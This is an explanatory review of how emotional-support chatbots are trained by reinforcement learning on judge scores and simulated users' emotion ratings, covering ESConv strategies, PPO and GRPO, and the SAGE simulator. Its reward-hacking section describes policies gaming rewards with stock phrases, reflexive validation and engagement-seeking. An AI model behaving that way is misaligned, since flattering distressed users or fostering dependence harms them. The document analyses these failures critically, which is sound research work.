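# Training Emotional-Support Chatbots with Reinforcement Learning on Judge Scores and Simulated Users' Emotions

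## What it means to train a supportive chatbot on model-generated rewards

Emotional-support chatbots try to comfort distressed people and help them cope. Researchers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. A chess program's reward comes from the result of the game, but a support chatbot's usually comes from a second language model, which either grades the chatbot's replies or plays the distressed person and rates how that person feels.

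### Support without an answer key

Researchers call this task emotional support conversation. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined it as the support that friends, peers and relatives give one another, as distinct from professional counselling. Later work has mostly kept this definition. The supporter explores what is wrong, comforts the person, and then helps them act on the problem, going back a stage when needed. Typical subjects are academic stress, a quarrel or a worry about the future.

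Liu and colleagues took this scheme from Clara Hill's theory of helping skills and simplified it for helpers without clinical training. They replaced Hill's insight stage, in which the helper leads someone to a new understanding of their own behaviour, with comforting, and they left out the skill of challenging a person's irrational beliefs. Both changes were prudent, but they left the field with a scheme that has no set strategy for telling someone they may be mistaken, which matters once a training signal starts to favour agreement.

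A short script can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, but no comparable check exists for a reply to a student who writes that she has failed an exam and cannot face her parents. A supporter could ask what happened, acknowledge how hard it must be, or suggest a way to raise the subject at home, and any of these could be a good reply. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, call such dialogue "non-verifiable" for this reason. They add that the same person may need reassurance first, then understanding, and only later practical guidance, so advice that would help at the sixth turn can offend at the first. Records of human conversations do not solve this problem, because each one contains only the reply that one supporter happened to write.

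### Once round the training loop

Developers train a model called the *policy*, which produces the next reply from the conversation so far. In the best-known case, *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent team raised a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a benchmark of simulated support conversations. Their training loop starts with a scenario that specifies a character, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A large language model, the *simulated user*, plays that character and sends the first message.

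After each reply from the policy, the simulated user answers a series of questions about how the reply would make the character feel, revises an *emotion score* between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. Each complete practice conversation is a *rollout*, and its final emotion score divided by 100 is the *reward*, which training tries to raise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly so that replies from high-reward rollouts become more probable and replies from low-reward rollouts less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

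The scorer determines what the policy learns, and researchers have used very different scorers. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small planner to pick the type of the chatbot's next reply, such as a question or a suggestion, without changing the chatbot itself. After each exchange, a separate language model, called the critic, answered a multiple-choice question about whether the person's problem was solved. They sampled its answer ten times and averaged the results. Each turn without success incurred a small penalty, so shorter conversations scored higher.

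*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulated user in the loop above as a tool for comparing existing chatbots. An *LLM judge* is a language model outside the conversation that reads replies and scores or compares them, usually against a *rubric* (a written list of criteria, often weighted). Huang and colleagues generate a new rubric at every turn, so understanding might count most at one point and practical help at another.

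A learned reward model has no written criteria. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers collect pairs of replies with one marked as better and train a network to score that reply higher. Developers can't read and dispute the model as they could a rubric, so they can only probe it from outside.

Clinicians can also supply the judgement, but they can't grade every practice conversation in a training run. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards professional care. *EmoLLM* (2026), by contrast, uses a single commercial model, gpt-5-mini, both to play the user and to judge the replies, so any blind spot in that model affects both the simulated user and the scores.

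### PPO and GRPO

A final emotion score of 60 is good for a suspicious, angry character but poor for one who cheers up easily. Learning algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout or turn did than a baseline. The two most used algorithms in this field differ mainly in how they set the baseline.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually trains a second network to predict the reward. Suppose this network predicts that conversations from a given opening will end at an emotion score of 65. A rollout that ends at 50 then has an advantage of roughly −15, and its replies become less probable. (Real implementations spread the advantage over the tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds its text.)

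PPO also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, said that unrestrained maximisation would produce excessively large updates. PPO therefore compares how probable each token is under the new policy and under the policy that produced it. With a margin of 20 per cent, the objective gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token from a good rollout once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR Else* that this clipping puts no hard limit on how far the policy can drift over many updates. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a frozen copy of the model it started from.

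GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the brake and drops the second network. It runs the policy several times on the same prompt and lets the group supply its own baseline. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Take four conversations that start from the same scenario and end at emotion scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90. The mean is 60. The squared differences from it are 900, 100, 100 and 900, which average 500, and the square root of 500 is 22.4.

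| Final emotion score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | −1.34 |
| 50 | −10 | −0.45 |
| 70 | +10 | +0.45 |
| 90 | +30 | +1.34 |

The update makes the replies in the two lower-scoring conversations less probable and those in the two higher-scoring ones more probable. Its effect is weighted three times as heavily for the conversation that ended at 90 as for the one that ended at 70. Dividing the scores by 100 first would not change the advantages, because the scale cancels out. Rane and colleagues note that the figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four here, which gives a standard deviation of 25.8 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39.

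Suppose that the four conversations end at 85, 86, 87 and 88. The formula yields the same four advantages. A spread of three points, which may be only noise in the simulated user's arithmetic, moves the policy as much as a spread of sixty, and the conversation that ended at 85 counts as a failure. Four bad conversations that end at 5, 6, 7 and 8 also produce the same advantages, so training reinforces the least bad one most strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias in general terms, explaining that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantage wherever a group's results barely differ.

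Every token in a rollout also receives that rollout's advantage, so a clumsy third reply in the conversation that ended at 90 becomes more probable along with the good ones. Deciding which turns deserve the credit is called *credit assignment*. Comparing single replies instead of whole conversations avoids part of this problem. *EmoLLM* does this by sampling four candidates at each turn and having the judge score them side by side.

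### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward in ways its developers did not want. It requires no intent, because training updates make high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that scored well through a trick.

*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early support chatbot whose reward came partly from an emotion classifier, a program that labels the feeling in a piece of text. The classifier was right 66 per cent of the time. One term of the reward measured how much more positive the chatbot's reply sounded than the user's message. The chatbot could raise this score by answering every sad message with "Come on!" Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and added rewards for replies that fit the conversation.

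Later rewards are harder to exploit, but models still tend to exploit them. In the Tencent work, Wang, Ma and colleagues report that models which did not write out their reasoning before replying tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". Those models still scored far above the untrained one, so the reward alone would not have revealed the habit. The team also tested whether the gains came simply from longer replies and concluded that they did not. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PEER* that reinforcement learning can amplify repetitive replies, and they give redundant ones less weight during training.

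In emotional support, the ways of gaming the reward that worry researchers most are pleasant for the user and can look like warmth in a transcript. A policy may learn *reflexive validation*, which means endorsing a user's feelings or opinions by default, whether or not that helps or is warranted. It may also learn *engagement-seeking*, which means prolonging use or deepening attachment without serving the user.

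### The chain of stand-ins

When a woman tells a chatbot that her sister no longer answers her calls, the conversation should ultimately do her good, next month as well as tonight. That is hard to measure, so a researcher may ask how she feels when the chat ends. If nobody can ask her, someone else can read the transcript and rate it, and if training needs more ratings than people can give, a language model can produce them. The model's score is then a proxy for a third party's rating, which is a proxy for the feeling of the recipient (the person the support is for), which is a proxy for the recipient's good. Each substitution makes the number easier to obtain but adds another way for it to be wrong.

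In Liu and colleagues' study, the people who sought help rated their own distress from 1 to 5 before and after the chat, and scored the supporter's helpfulness during it. Third-party ratings are far more common in later work. Huang and colleagues, for example, drew on conversations with human users but had three annotators compare each pair of possible replies, and took the majority vote. An outside reader can judge whether a reply is kind and to the point, but has to guess whether it helped the woman with the silent sister.

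A simulated user's score is still an outside guess, even though it comes in the recipient's own voice. A language model reads the transcript and estimates how an invented character would feel. Zhang and colleagues defended their emotion score by showing that it correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire on the quality of helping relationships. But a language model, DeepSeek-V3, filled in the questionnaire instead of a person. It worked from the inner thoughts that the simulated user had generated, and it was also the default model for the simulated user. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the scores track anyone's feelings, though it is decent evidence that they are coherent. The word "verifiable" in the full title of the Tencent paper is similarly narrow. It means that the score follows from set reasoning steps, and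 nobody has checked the score against a person in the same conversation.

The last link would be weak even if recipients' ratings were perfect. The woman may log off relieved because the chatbot agreed that her sister was entirely to blame, yet be further from reconciliation than when she started. Liu and colleagues made a milder version of this point, writing that a supporter who only comforts, without encouraging action, may not help much.

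### From imitating people to learning from scores

For most of its short history, the field avoided these problems by training chatbots to imitate people. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of AI dialogue systems for mental health published between 2020 and May 2024. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2020 to 62 in 2023. The earlier systems were mostly specialised networks, many of them trained on ESConv, Liu and colleagues' collection of human support conversations. General-purpose language models then became dominant. Their replies were more fluent, but they raised new doubts about reliability.

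Imitation teaches a model what supporters tend to write, but gives it no signal about whether the conversation helped. In the planner study by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT with a plain prompt solved the simulated person's problem in 77 per cent of 130 test cases. Adding a planner that had only imitated human dialogues lowered this to 73 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 85. The gap between the plain prompt and the finished planner is ten conversations, and ChatGPT played both speakers and judged the outcome, so the result is better evidence that the method is promising than that it helps people. Imitation still has a supporting role in later work. *ESCRAG-R1*, for example, begins with supervised training that teaches the model the format of its answers before training on rewards starts.

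More recent work focuses on how to design the reward and assign it to individual turns. Huang and colleagues change the reward criteria as the conversation unfolds, and *MICA* (2026) scores each turn by the immediate progress it brings and the gains that follow.

A developer starting such a project today makes choices in roughly the order of the training loop. The first are which *support strategies* to include, meaning types of supportive move such as questioning or reflecting feelings, and whether a planner should choose among them. The developer then has to build a simulated user whose emotion score responds sensibly to what the policy writes, decide whether the reward should come from that score or from a judge, rubric or reward model, and decide how to divide the reward among the turns. The developer first tests the model with judges and simulated users that were not used in training,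 then checks whether it merely agrees and reassures and whether it fosters dependence, and only then tests it with people. Conversations about suicide and other crises need clinicians from the start.

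## Choosing the next move: support strategies and planners

Most researchers who train a chatbot to choose its next supportive move take their list of moves from ESConv, a dataset of human support conversations that Liu and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues found 330 citations of the dataset as of June 2025. How Liu's team collected and filtered the conversations therefore affects much of what later systems have learned.

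### How ESConv came about

Crowdworkers took part as supporters or seekers. Applicants for the supporter role took a tutorial with a short lesson and quiz for each of three stages (exploration, comforting and action) and each of eight strategies, and 425 of 5,449 passed. Seekers described a problem, and in three quarters of the conversations it was one they had at the time. The supporter picked a strategy before writing each message, and the seeker rated the helpfulness of every two supporter messages from one to five stars.

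| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks the seeker to say more | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account in other words | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names what the seeker seems to feel | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Mentions a similar experience | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Encourages the seeker | 16.1% |
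| Providing suggestions | Proposes something to do | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts | 6.1% |
| Others | Greets, thanks, makes small talk | 18.1% |

Supporters tended to ask questions early and make suggestions late, while reassurance kept a fairly steady share throughout.

Seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it, on a scale of 1 to 5, but this fall is hard to interpret. The team kept 1,053 of 2,472 conversations, and normally kept a conversation only if the seeker's distress fell by at least one point. If the average covers the published conversations, as it appears to, this selection made the average fall larger. In 130 conversations that met the other criteria, the seeker had reported no such fall. The team concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale, and it revised and included 92 per cent of these conversations. The study also had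 no comparison group, so nobody knows how far distress would have fallen after a 23-minute chat about something else.

Later researchers adopted the eight labels and mostly kept the assumption that one label describes one turn. Some also used the seekers' descriptions of their problems as scripts for simulated users, and others trained models to predict the star ratings.

### Strategy choice as a decision process

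Researchers usually describe a planner's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices in sequence. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the strategy, and the seeker's answer produces the next state. The planner tries to make its total reward over a conversation of *T* turns as high as possible:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

The total matters because some moves help mainly in later turns. The student who has failed an exam and can't face her parents may find it less comforting to be asked what she expects them to do than to be reassured. But her answer might reveal that they pay her rent, and the chatbot could address that in a suggestion two turns later.

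Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, built this delay into the choice. Their system, MultiESC, gives each candidate strategy *s* a score:

$$F(s) = g(s) + \lambda\,h(s)$$

The first term, *g*, is the logarithm of the probability that a human supporter would use the strategy at this point. (The printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, probably by mistake, since it would favour the least likely strategy.) The second term, *h*, estimates the star rating that would follow. One network lists the six most probable strategy sequences over a two-turn horizon, and another predicts the rating after each. The system multiplies each rating by the probability of its sequence and adds the results. The weight λ is 0.7.

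Suppose human supporters would choose reassurance with probability 0.4 and a question with probability 0.3, and the forecast ratings are 3.6 and 4.2 respectively. Reassurance scores −0.92 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 1.60, and the question scores −1.20 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 1.74. The system asks the question, although a system that only imitated human supporters would have chosen reassurance.

MultiESC chose the same strategy as the human supporter in 42.0 per cent of turns, compared with 38.8 per cent without the lookahead term. Four graduate students played seekers in 128 test cases. They preferred the full system in 46 per cent of comparisons and the version without lookahead in 32 per cent. The full system was better at exploring the problem and making suggestions, but no better at empathy.

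The rating predictor was trained on ratings from real seekers, which is unusual among reward signals in this field. However, four in five ESConv ratings are four or five stars, so the training data contain few examples of support going badly. The predictor also uses only the names of the planned strategies and a summary of the conversation so far, so a clumsy suggestion and a thoughtful one get the same forecast.

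Zhou and colleagues did not use strategy labels. Their policy chooses among internal modules that predict either the user's emotions or keywords that would keep the reply on topic. The emotion-classifier part of their reward favours cheerful replies, and could have taught the chatbot to answer everything with "Come on!" Another part favours replies whose tone is close to that of the user's next message. That message comes from the ESConv transcript, where the user was answering a human supporter, so this part of the reward doesn't measure how anyone reacted to the model's reply.

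On the cheerfulness measure, Zhou's system scored 0.743 against 0.658 for the runner-up, an older empathy model called MoEL. MoEL often produced stock lines such as "I am glad I could help you", which the classifier rated as highly positive, so a high score is weak evidence that a system is supportive. In a more informative test, three crowdworkers played seekers in 100 situations and found Zhou's system more supportive than a model from Liu's team in 59 per cent of comparisons and less supportive in 34 per cent.

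### A critic that answers in words

Deng and colleagues returned to the eight strategies. Their small planner first learns to copy the ESConv supporters, then trains on reactions in 1,000 simulated conversations. Each strategy name stands for a one-sentence instruction to ChatGPT, which plays the therapist. For "Question", the instruction is to ask the patient to elaborate.

The critic chooses among four answers about the patient, each with a numerical value:

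| Critic's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better, but the issue remains | 0.5 |
| The patient's issue is solved | 1 |

Suppose that the critic's ten sampled answers are "the same" once, "better" five times and "solved" four times. The average is

$$\frac{1 \times (-0.5) + 5 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 1}{10} = 0.6$$

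The threshold for success is 0.5, so the conversation ends and the planner receives 0.6. Below the threshold, the planner receives −0.1 and the conversation continues, up to a limit of eight turns. If success comes at turn four, the three earlier turns have each earned −0.1. Each choice is credited with the sum of the rewards from its own turn onwards, so (ignoring a tiny discount) the four choices receive 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in order. If the same success had come at turn two, the first choice would have received 0.5.

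The threshold is generous. Nine answers of "better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, which counts as success even though nine of the ten answers indicate that the issue remained. Ten answers of "better" average exactly 0.5, which counts as success in the main text but not in the appendix.

Deng and colleagues compared the critic's verdicts with labels from human annotators. The critic's F1 score, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100, rose from 88.2 with one sample to 93.4 with ten. Like the critic, though, the annotators were outside readers.

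Removing the copying phase lowered the planner's success rate by less than one point, to 83.8 per cent. Human judges also compared the planner with a rival chatbot that consults a second language model as an expert before each reply. They preferred the planner's suggestions by 52 per cent to 12, but the rival's comforting by 27 per cent to 14. Rewarding a planner for solving the problem quickly would push it towards suggestions and away from comforting, though the rival's expert also tended towards empathy, which may explain part of the gap.

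### Favourite strategies

In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ESConv. The models often chose a different strategy from the human supporter and clearly preferred a particular one.

Papers differ on which support strategies models favour. *SweetieChat* (2024) lists offering hope, reassurance and suggestions, and argues that models rush to solutions before they understand the seeker. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) cites studies in which models rarely made suggestions. In its own tests, no single strategy dominated, and reassurance, reflection of feelings, questions and suggestions were all common. Those tests let models combine several strategies in one reply, so the difference may be due as much to the instructions as to the models.

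Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, traced strategy preference bias to the limits of a model's knowledge about choosing strategies. They sorted cases by those limits and trained with a reward that combines accuracy and confidence. They measured confidence by entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability evenly across options and low when it concentrates on one.

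Reinforcement learning can also lead planners to overuse a few strategies. In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues examined four planners in three kinds of dialogue and found that all four favoured a narrow set of strategies. They point to the planners' reliance on language models for both simulation and feedback as a cause. Once a planner finds a strategy that reliably earns reward, it has little incentive to try others, and the same risk applies to policies trained on a simulated user's emotion score.

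### Preference training

Preference training gives a model two replies to the same conversation, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The usual algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model.

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) applies this idea to the choice of strategy at each turn. Imitation training treats a single human reply as correct, so a model can't learn that a question would have been slightly better than a suggestion and much better than a personal anecdote. The method creates such comparisons with Monte Carlo tree search. From a given point in a conversation, a program tries several strategies, simulates what follows, scores the results and spends more of its remaining attempts on the promising branches. Good and bad choices from the same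 point then form training pairs. The simulated supporter is instructed to give short, informal replies, mostly under 25 words, so the pairs represent casual chat better than long written answers.

A preference pair like this can differ in both strategy and tone. If a gently worded question beats a blunt suggestion, the preference doesn't show whether the strategy or the tone made the difference. *DecoupledESC*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, therefore separates choosing a strategy from writing the reply and trains each on its own preferences.

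Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, rewarded replies that led seekers to express personal values, such as self-direction or benevolence, instead of relying on sentiment scores. A sentiment classifier had given a seeker's polite "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758, but only 0.583 to a message in which a seeker resolved to change while admitting that it would be hard. The team had also found that among ESConv seekers who started at maximum distress, those who improved most expressed more positive values in their last four turns (7.9 on average, against 6.5). This is only a correlation, and people who already feel better may talk more about what matters to them.

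The system chooses target values at each turn. The reward is the number of times these values appear in the seeker's next few messages, with later messages discounted. At a discount of 0.9, two appearances in the next message and one in the message after it give a reward of 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. Each turn had two candidate replies, only one of which drew on a model trained on Reddit support threads. The pair was added to the training data only if the two rewards differed by more than a set margin.

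In tests with simulated seekers, the model beat most rivals on support skills and on the values that seekers expressed, but it was only competitive at relieving their distress. Two therapists who co-authored the paper praised how the model acknowledged seekers' difficulties and brought out the positive side of their situations. The test still used the sentiment classifier, since a conversation could count as complete once the seeker's positivity score reached 0.6 and the message included thanks. The results excluded conversations that did not finish within 20 turns, which may have removed some of the least successful ones.

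### More than one label per turn

Much of the work from 2026 starts from the observation that labelling a reply with just one of eight strategies gives little information about it. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, found two or more strategies in 17.7 per cent of ESConv supporter turns. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to write a reply one strategy at a time and decide after each whether to stop. The reward is mainly the similarity between the model's sequence of strategies and the human supporter's. If the supporter disclosed something personal, gave reassurance and then asked a question, a model that only reassures and asks is one edit away from that three-strategy sequence, so its similarity score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

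The trained model reproduced the human's full sequence of strategies in 33.5 per cent of turns, compared with 25.2 per cent for a version limited to one strategy. Its rate was 13.4 per cent on turns where the human had used several strategies, and it combined strategies in only 7.7 per cent of its replies.

*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, replaced labels with written instructions. Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, annotated 910 successful and 196 failed conversations. For each supporter reply, it recorded the seeker's state beforehand, the supporter's action (from a list of 17) and the change in the seeker afterwards. It then turned recurring patterns into 27 "skills", documents that set out when to use an approach, what to do and what to avoid. The chatbot loads these documents as it talks, so its parameters stay the same.

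The team then ran 500 simulated conversations to find weaknesses, and Claude rewrote nine skills and drafted twelve new ones. The team kept a change only if conversations with 15 difficult simulated seekers all ended in success or their average emotion score rose, which left 34 skills. With these skills, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus rose from 66.4 to 72.1 on SAGE, a benchmark of 100 simulated support conversations scored by the user's final emotion. The number of conversations reaching the top score rose from 13 to 31. The benchmark used different characters from the refinement stage but the same simulation and scoring method, so the skills may partly be fitted to that scorer. The skills' warnings are also based on limited evidence, because only 484 of the 10,181 clear emotional changes in the source conversations were negative.

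*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept strategy labels but drew a finer signal from tree search. A language model scores each simulated reply out of five for empathy, information, naturalness and strategic effect. The first three scores are weighted 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the sum is divided by 2.5 so that the maximum is 1. Scores of 4, 3, 4 and 5 therefore give 2.1 / 2.5 = 0.84.

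Training then treats value as a flow that divides among the possible strategies in proportion to their probabilities. If the flow at one point is 1.0 and the planner asks a question with probability 0.6, the flow after the question should be 0.6. If the search results imply a flow of 0.8 instead, training raises the probability of the question and adjusts the network that helps to estimate the flow. The rule applies to every stretch of a simulated conversation, so a good ending also affects earlier choices. The system matched the human strategy in 65.1 per cent of ESConv cases, compared with 62.0 per cent for the next-best system.

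Strategy labels also don't capture differences in wording, so *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the strategy and the wording separately. The policy writes the name of a strategy and then the reply, while a second network predicts the final reward before and after the policy chooses the strategy. Suppose the prediction is 0.50 at first and 0.60 after the policy chooses to make a suggestion. Two differently worded suggestions then lead to final rewards of 0.45 and 0.75, an average of 0.60. The strategy's advantage is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10, and the first wording's is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. Training therefore makes suggestions more likely in that situation and the first wording less likely.

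A language model rates emotional improvement and the feasibility of the seeker's action plan, each from 0 to 4, and the final reward is the sum of the two ratings divided by eight. A conversation that leaves someone greatly relieved but without a plan would earn 0.5, even if that person only wanted a listener. With this training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as planners built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 in a test with simulated users that keep a running record of a character's beliefs, intentions and mood.

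### What a match with human strategies can show

Accuracy figures for strategy choice vary widely with the test. MultiESC's 42.0 per cent was the best result in its 2022 comparison, yet in Zou's tests an untrained GPT-4o reached 58.4 per cent on ESConv. GPT-5 scored 0.67 per cent in the multi-strategy study, which counted a match only when a model reproduced the whole human sequence of strategies. Its replies also differed in length from the human ones far more than any other model's did. The measure penalises a model for writing at a different length from a crowdworker in a chat window, so the low score probably doesn't mean that GPT-5 can't comfort people.

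Each test case also treats one supporter's choice as the only right answer. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user complains that friends mock their face. The human supporter reassures the user that they are surely handsome and that the friends are perhaps jealous, while MultiESC asks whether the user has tried talking to the friends. The metric counts MultiESC's choice as an error, although asking before comforting follows the order of stages in Liu's own framework.

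Liu and colleagues found an early sign that people may prefer a chatbot whose replies match human transcripts less closely. They trained one chatbot to predict a strategy before each reply and another to reply directly. The first chatbot's replies overlapped slightly less with the human ones, but people who chatted with both preferred the first in 51 of 100 comparisons and the second in 34.

In another test, people preferred the strategy-predicting chatbot by 56 to 36 over one that drew its strategies at random in the usual proportions, so the timing of strategies seems to matter. The difference was clear for exploring problems and making suggestions, but the 47 to 39 result on comforting could be chance. These comparisons are more direct evidence that strategies help than any accuracy score, though they measured preferences between chatbots, not changes in distress.

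Strategy accuracy can still help diagnose a model that never asks questions or that reassures at every turn, and it can show whether training has moved a model closer to ordinary human practice. It can't show that human practice made seekers feel better, because ESConv kept mostly conversations in which they did and doesn't record which messages helped. Each label also covers good and bad uses of the same strategy. Liu and colleagues warn that telling someone to go for a walk before finding out what is wrong may be offensive or even harmful, but their scheme gives that advice the same label as a practical plan for telling the student's parents about the exam.

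## Building a simulated user that reports its feelings

A simulated user playing the student who failed her exam can at least report a feeling after each reply, whereas a strategy label can't show whether a suggestion helped her. The best-known design is SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), by Zhang and colleagues. The name refers to both the simulated user and the benchmark that uses it.

### Writing the character

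Each SAGE character has a persona, a background story, a stated goal and a hidden intention. To make a persona, a program draws three character traits, three sentences that someone might say to a friend, and an age. A language model expands these into a profile with a name, job, habits, hobbies and manner of speaking. The traits for support conversations include anger, suspicion and anxiety.

The program then picks an event, such as a break-up, and a hidden intention. The model writes a background story around them, with a timeline, the people in conflict and the solutions the character has tried without success. Every character has the same stated goal of having a sincere, personal talk that meets their emotional needs. The character also pursues the hidden intention but must not reveal it.

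| What the character secretly wants | Benchmark conversations |
|---|---|
| Advice that helps with the current difficulty | 15 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 13 |
| Sincere praise for something specific they did | 13 |
| Guidance in reflecting on the incident | 13 |
| An attentive listener while they let their feelings out | 12 |
| A balanced analysis of what went wrong | 12 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 11 |
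| Agreement that they are not at fault | 11 |

Before the conversation starts, the model also writes reaction rules for the scene. They cover how the character talks in a good, middling or bad mood, and which kinds of reply raise or lower the emotion score. If the character wants to vent, for example, patient listening might raise the score and quick advice might lower it.

The rules make the scores more consistent, but they also fix in advance what counts as good support. For the eleven characters who want to hear that they did nothing wrong, the score depends on that wish, not on who was at fault. Wang and colleagues gave the same intention to 66 of the 500 characters in their training set. Another 132 want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis, so agreeing with the user won't always raise the score.

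### Two turns with one character

After each reply from the chatbot, the simulated user goes through two chains of reasoning. The first produces, in order, what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character is thinking, how the character feels about the reply, and a number from −10 to +10, which the program adds to the emotion score.

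The second chain writes the character's next message. It receives the first four answers and a description of the character's current mood, which depends on the score. From 70 upwards the character responds warmly, from 40 to 69 neutrally, and from 10 to 39 negatively. At 100 the character thanks the chatbot and says goodbye, and below 10 the character leaves. The chain selects an attitude, aim, tone and content, then writes a short message.

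In an example from Zhang's team, a character with a score of 40 says they have been going to a lot of events but something always feels missing. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests they may be looking for a deeper connection and asks which piece is missing. The score rises 10 points, the maximum, to 50, and the character agrees that the emptiness is obvious.

The same opening led to different scores with other chatbots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score fell to 30. The character replied that they come home to an empty house and doubted the chatbot understood such loneliness. The score went to 35 with DeepSeek-R1 and 45 with OpenAI's o3.

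Suppose that in an invented second turn of GPT-4o's conversation, the character secretly wants deep empathy, but the chatbot promises that everything will be fine once they meet the right people. The first chain would classify this as reassurance that misses the intention and leaves the character feeling brushed off. If it then produced a change of −7, the score would drop from 50 to 43, which is still in the neutral range, and the character would answer without much enthusiasm. A question about what the evenings after these events are like might instead earn +8 and raise the score to 58.

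The character starts at 40 and needs at least six excellent replies to reach 100, while four terrible ones would end the conversation. Wang and colleagues give the cap on training conversations as ten turns in the main text but eight in the appendix. With eight, a chatbot would have to gain an average of 7.5 points per reply to reach 100, so a slow start would make that difficult.

### What the validation compares

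The emotion score's correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard inventory may be due in large part to both numbers depending on the same text. DeepSeek-V3 filled in a 12-item version of the questionnaire from the characters' inner thoughts, which appear in the first reasoning chain just before the change in emotion score. If a thought says that the character feels brushed off, the chain will tend to continue with a negative number. When the same model later reads that thought to fill in the questionnaire, it will tend to answer that the other person did not understand.

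The second correlation, 0.79, is with ratings of the dialogue's empathy, which DeepSeek-V3 also supplied. It read the conversation without the inner thoughts and rated it on three criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote: how natural the chatbot was, how attentive it was, and how much connection the user would feel. But the conversation includes the character's own lines, and the second chain writes warmer lines when the score is high. A rater could therefore infer much of the score from those lines without judging the chatbot's replies.

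Both correlations show that the simulated user's thoughts, words and numbers are consistent with each other, but an error common to all three would not lower the correlations. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 overestimated how much lonely people enjoy a polished metaphor, the score and both sets of ratings would rise together whenever a chatbot used one.

Changing the model that plays the user is a somewhat harder test. When four different models played the user, the correlations between their rankings of ten chatbots ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. (An appendix says that every pair exceeded 0.91, but the published table contradicts this.) The average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o, which rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" A chatbot's rank is therefore fairly stable, but its score means little unless one knows which model played the user.

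In one check, four human annotators received the same information as the simulator at 100 points across various conversations and said whether the character's emotion should go up or down. The simulator's answer matched an individual annotator's 85 per cent of the time and the majority's 90 per cent, while the annotators agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time. They also judged the simulator's inner thoughts and its predicted changes in emotion to be reasonable 89.5 per cent of the time. These results are the paper's best evidence that the simulator follows its script, but they don't show how real people, such as bereaved students, feel, because the character is invented and the script already described its reactions.

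### "Verifiable" and "deterministic"

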